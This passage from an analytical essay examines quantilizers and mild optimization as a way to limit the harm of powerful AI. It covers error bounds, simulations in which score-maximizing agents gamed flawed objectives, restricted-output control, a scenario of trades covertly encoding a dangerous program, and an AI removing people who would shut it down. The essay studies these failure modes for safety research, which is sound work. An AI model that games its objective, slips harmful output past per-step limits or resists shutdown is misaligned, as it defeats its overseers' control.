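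Kwa calls some of the assumptions unrealistic and says the model omits several things, including human oversight and how a real system chooses plans. Still, the game shows that the sixth step requires an argument that, among the plans trusted people might write, most of the successful ones gain power at other people's expense. Kwa notes that a quantilizer can do no better than a random plan that meets the specification, so if most of those plans are unsafe, the quantilizer is too. Bensinger holds that view of successful plans in general, but his thought experiment draws from every plan that could be written, and the share of unsafe plans may be quite different among those written by careful scientists.

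Even in the deadly version, the objective is at fault, because it counts finishing the tower as success whether or not the operator survives. If the specification required a living operator, the machine would have to place 75 normal bricks in a row, which kills no one and takes 150 bits of selection instead of about 139.

### What the factor of 1/q measures

The quantilizer's bound contains q but no objective, yet it doesn't establish the strength view, because it is only an upper limit on expected harm. With 40 bits of selection, the bound allows a system to be about a trillion times as dangerous as the people it copies, but doesn't show that it is.

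In *Another view of quantilizers*, a 2016 forum post, Taylor instead traced the factor to the k/q rule's worst case, in which an adversary places the score's errors where they do the most damage. Arbital adds that if an outcome was very improbable under the status quo, such an adversary can make it very bad. A quantilizer therefore avoids narrowing the future too much, even when narrowing it further would lead to a wonderful outcome.

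On this reading, the bound assumes a pessimistic form of the proxy view. In the factory example, the risk of poisoning the river after 6.6 bits of selection can be anywhere from zero to the bound of one in 1,000, which it reaches only in the worst case, depending on where the score ranks the poisonous plans.

Pessimism may be more justified when optimization is stronger. *Embedded Agency* (2019) ranks the four forms of Goodhart's law by how much optimization they tend to require, from least to most, as regressional, causal, extremal and adversarial. A rich enough space of options is bound to contain some that work against whoever is searching it.

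If that is right, the imaginary adversary describes reality better as q shrinks. This is the best reason to take the factor of 1/q seriously at 40 bits, even if it exaggerates the risk at six. But how small q must be before adversarial options appear depends on the base distribution. The space of all possible plans certainly contains such options, while the plans of trusted scientists might contain very few.

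### When quantilizing is the right hedge

Carey studied which kinds of error make quantilizing the best response. A plan's true value V is its score U plus I, the part of the value that the score leaves out. Carey assumes that I averages at least −k over the base distribution, meaning that the people who wrote the plans did not themselves lose much through what they forgot to put in the score. The best strategy then depends on the upper and lower bounds on I.

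If the score can overrate plans but never underrate them, quantilizing gives the best guarantee, with a possible loss of k/q. If the score can also underrate plans by up to c, the possible loss grows by (1 − q)c/q, because the plans the quantilizer discards may be the ones whose hidden benefits offset the hidden harms of the plans it keeps. With q = 0.01 and c = 0.5, this adds 49.5 to the possible loss.

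If plans can be much better than their scores but never worse by more than c, quantilizing is never the best choice. The laboratory should either take the top-scoring plan, since it can't lose more than c, or copy the scientists.

And if I has no limit in either direction, only copying the scientists has any guarantee. Carey thinks this is the right model for a fully general, autonomous task, whose consequences spread in complicated ways for a very long time. A transformative task is likely to be of that kind, so a quantilizer's guarantee could fail at q = 0.5, long before the rarity of success becomes a problem. Taylor's rule avoids this by limiting the average size of the errors, so that errors in opposite directions can't cancel out. But that average may be enormous for actions with very large and lasting effects.

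Carey also tried quantilizing in three simulations, each with a flawed score. One scored a car in a valley on how far right it moved, though the true goal was to finish quickly. Another scored a hopping robot on how far it leaned forward instead of how far and how long it traveled. The last scored a pinball game on its points, while the true objective subtracted a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers.

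In all three simulations, systems trained to maximize the score gamed it and did worse on the true objective than the quantilizers. In the hopping task, a quantilizer with q = 0.01, which learned from roughly the best 38 of 3,835 recorded attempts, also clearly outperformed plain imitation of people. In the car and pinball tasks, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation, although pinball was the only task where the theory gave them a guarantee. A real quantilizer sees only a sample of the base distribution and copies it imperfectly, and either problem can outweigh the benefit of selection. None of these tasks required a rare success, so they provide little evidence about the first step of the argument.

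Carey listed four requirements for real tasks. Doing somewhat better than people has to be enough. Everything important has to appear either in the score or in the way people already act. The system must not make large hidden benefits rarer. And the score has to rise steeply enough to justify departing from what people do. Carey wrote in 2019 that it was still unclear whether any pivotal task meets these requirements.

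### Whether any q works

In 2017, Stuart Armstrong doubted that there would always be a good value of q. Suppose that one plan in a million is both safe and excellent, and that one in a billion scores even higher but is disastrous. With q = 0.001, the quantilizer picks an excellent plan only about one time in a thousand and otherwise picks a mediocre one. With q = 10⁻⁹, it always picks a disastrous plan. With q = 10⁻⁶, it picks an excellent plan 99.9% of the time and a disastrous one 0.1% of the time.

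This window exists because excellent plans are 1,000 times as common as disasters. If the two were equally common, a quantilizer would be at least as likely to choose a disaster as an excellent plan, whatever its q. Armstrong also describes a worse case, in which a high score requires doing a great deal of harm. The problem there is that the designers chose a terrible score, and no quantilizer can fix that.

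Armstrong considered a different rule, which picks at random among plans that score within a few percent of the maximum. It is less likely to pick a mediocre plan but more likely to pick a disastrous one, since the disastrous plans have the highest scores.

His more promising suggestion was to arrange the task so that a safe, high-scoring plan certainly exists. Designers could ask for a single paperclip, give no reward for any more, and leave simple machinery for melting and stretching steel nearby. People can see how to make a paperclip this way, so they can be fairly confident that at least one safe plan works, and there are probably many similar ones. This raises the base probability of success, which is needed to keep the ratio of harm to success low. But it relies on choosing a task that people already know how to do, so designers could not lay out the equipment for a cure that no one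 understands.

Taylor proposed another way to improve the ratio, called targeted impact. According to MIRI's summary, a quantilizer might need to have low impact only in a restricted domain, which could bring more of the benefits of maximizing without a proportional increase in harm. In the factory, for example, the software could select very strongly among arrangements of the machines, but make no combination of choices that affect the river more than 100 times as likely as it would be with the engineers. If harm depends only on the drains and tanks, its probability rises at most a hundredfold, even though the complete design is a trillion times likelier than it would be with the engineers. The second step of the argument still holds for complete designs, but the limit on harm no longer weakens as those designs become likelier.

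This requires knowing which parts of a plan can do harm. People may know that for a building, but it is much harder to know for a research program whose results nobody can foresee. Jermyn reported not being able to follow Taylor's reasoning on this point, because it seemed to lead to the same quantilizer as before.

Improving the base distribution has a drawback too. If a model predicts with 99.9% confidence that a scientist will write one particular plan, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 will choose that plan at least 90% of the time, because all other plans together have a probability of only 0.1%, which quantilizing can raise at most a hundredfold. The more precisely the model predicts the scientist's plan, the less the quantilizer has to select from. Scientists could deliberately vary their plans, but this would help only if they trusted the variations.

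### A maximizer with five characters

A 2021 forum post called quantilizers a failure for a different reason. It argued that a quantilizer is effectively a perfect optimizer that can output only a limited number of bits.

Suppose plans are drawn at random from the base distribution and numbered in a long list. A plan in the top 2⁻ⁿ should appear within roughly the first 2ⁿ entries, so its number takes about n bits to write down. An optimizer that can send n bits, plus a small constant, can therefore do as well as a quantilizer with q = 2⁻ⁿ. The reverse also holds if the base distribution favors plans with short descriptions. A plan that takes n bits to describe then has a probability of about 2⁻ⁿ, so a quantilizer with q slightly smaller than 2⁻ⁿ does at least as well as the best such plan.

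At q = 10⁻¹², n is about 40, the length in bits of a five-character message. The post argued that people at MIRI had already considered controlling AI by restricting its communication and were not satisfied, so they should not be satisfied with quantilizers either.

The comparison illustrates how little a quantilizer adds to its base distribution, but it doesn't justify that conclusion. Its second half assumes that random strategies include short ones, such as walking to a computer and typing in a program that could build an unrestricted optimizer. Trusted people would seldom write such a plan. A commenter on the post described a coffee-making robot. If the base distribution consists of random motor commands, the robot almost always twitches on the floor, and q has to be tiny before it makes any coffee. If people steer the robot by joystick and succeed half the time, q = 0.25 is enough to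 do better than they do, which is equivalent to a superintelligence sending 2 bits to a machine that imitates people.

The equivalence also covers only how well the two systems score, not how much harm they do. If the trusted scientists write a million fresh plans and an optimizer may only name one of them, it can't choose a disaster that isn't on the list. A disaster with base probability p is on the list with probability at most a million times p, so the optimizer's chance of choosing it has the same upper limit as that of a quantilizer with q = 10⁻⁶. When each possible message stands for a plan from trusted people, restricting an optimizer's output is therefore safer than the critic supposed.

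Neither system is safe if each message is limited separately, for the same reason that the factory's tank and drains had to be chosen together. Taylor imagined an AI that buys or sells one share every minute. Each choice has a base probability of one half, so no single decision can become more than twice as likely. But if another computer records each purchase as a 0 and each sale as a 1, then runs the file as a program after a million minutes, the trades could form the code of a dangerous AI.

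### How much a useful system has to do

The argument first makes an assumption about competition between AI developers. Yudkowsky thinks the first developer will have at most two years to stop others from building a dangerous system, so he sets a high bar for what counts as a useful system. He thinks that if all the powerful actors held back together, they would only delay this race, unless progress in hardware and software stopped everywhere. His example of the power needed to stop everyone else is the ability to destroy all the world's GPUs, the chips used to train AI. He calls this a mild overestimate and says he would not actually recommend doing it.

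He claims that "There are no pivotal weak uses." His reasons are that people have looked for one without success and that there is no particular reason one should exist. He adds that anyone who could solve the problem without AI would already have done so, so anything able to solve it must do things people couldn't work out for themselves.

In 2015, Taylor asked but did not settle how an organization with a superintelligent AI could use a conservative agent, such as a quantilizer, to drastically reduce existential risk, for instance by shutting down rogue AI projects. She thought it would be useful to know which capabilities this requires, to see whether a conservative agent could supply them.

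A failed search for weak uses is some evidence that none exist, but much of Yudkowsky's answer depends on the forecast about competitors. If an agreement held competitors back for decades, a system could be useful by making medicines or checking software, without controlling what everyone else builds. The first step would also fail if transformative results can come from many ordinary pieces of work, none of them very rare. A quantilizer would not need 40 bits in either case.

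### The argument under each view

Supporters and critics of this argument often disagree about its sixth step without noticing, because they have different views of where danger comes from.

| View | Does "no guarantee" mean "dangerous"? | Mild optimization is | What would help most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength view | Yes, because the outcome is so rare | Useless for transformative tasks | A lower bar for usefulness |
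| Proxy view | No, because safety depends on the objective | Unnecessary if the objective is accurate on every plan within reach | A better objective |
| Middle view | Only if harm is common among the plans that remain | A stopgap | A safer base distribution, and a better objective that allows a smaller q |

If rarity itself is dangerous, the argument against mild optimization succeeds. A quantilizer that can find the cure would then be dangerous, because the cure is a one-in-a-trillion outcome. But a maximizer with a perfect objective would reach an equally rare outcome, so the argument gives no reason to prefer a maximizer or any other design. The laboratory could reduce the danger only by seeking a less rare outcome.

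Yudkowsky allows that a system could in principle be both strong and safe. He writes that the builders of a safe system would have to run it where it has the capability to kill everybody but has been "successfully designed to not do that", and he compares such systems to nuclear cores that need constant upkeep. He objects that weakness can't be what makes a pivotal system safe, but this leaves room for mild optimization as one precaution among several.

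On the proxy view, it doesn't matter much that the quantilizer's bound is empty, because safety never came from the bound. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives a guarantee for an objective known to be nearly right everywhere. Suppose that U and V never differ by more than ε on any available plan. The plan with the highest V has a U at most ε below its V. The plan with the highest U has a U at least as high as that, and its V is at most ε below its U. Maximizing U therefore loses at most 2ε compared with the best possible choice, however strong the optimization. Under those conditions, mild optimization is wasteful. With q = 0.01, it would reduce the chance of a cure from near certainty to one in ten billion.

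The condition is strict, though. Lean's check of the Riemann proof nearly met it for validity, but a laboratory's forecast of which plans will cure cancer does not.

Some people who blame the system's goals reject mild optimization because they think it does too little to prevent harm. One commenter called quantilizing a dead end because a system whose goal is only a few trillion paperclips may still get rid of the people who would shut it down. That is a good objection to a system that invents its own plans and stops at a modest target, but it is weaker against a quantilizer, whose chance of choosing such a plan is limited by its base distribution and q. A quantilizer with a bad goal becomes dangerous if its base distribution contains plans for removing people and q is small enough to give those plans a significant chance of being chosen.

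On the middle view, how much a quantilizer can do depends on how accurately its makers can specify its objective. By Taylor's k/q rule, 40 bits of selection would require an average error of about 10⁻¹² to keep the possible loss to 1. A laboratory with a less accurate objective could start with tasks that need only 10 bits and move on as the objective improves. Gillen's proposal to set q from a measured error would make that adjustment automatic. The forum reference page *Quantilization* describes quantilizers as more a theoretical tool than a buildable design, so even the first stage of such a plan would need engineering that nobody has done.

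The discussion of Gillen's proposal, *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* (2023), includes a plan in which the first very capable AI would optimize softly and help researchers find a more permanent and robust solution to alignment, which they would then use to build a more powerful AI. The mild optimizer would have to improve the objective, the base distribution or the methods of checking them before someone else built something stronger, but it would not have to cure cancer or disarm its competitors.

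Whether the helper escapes the argument depends on how rare the ideas needed to solve alignment are. If they are within 10 or 20 bits of what good researchers already write, a quantilizer could find them while its guarantee was still useful. If solving alignment takes a one-in-a-trillion idea, the helper needs 40 bits of optimization too, and the laboratory would have to use it before having the better objective that would make that much optimization safe.
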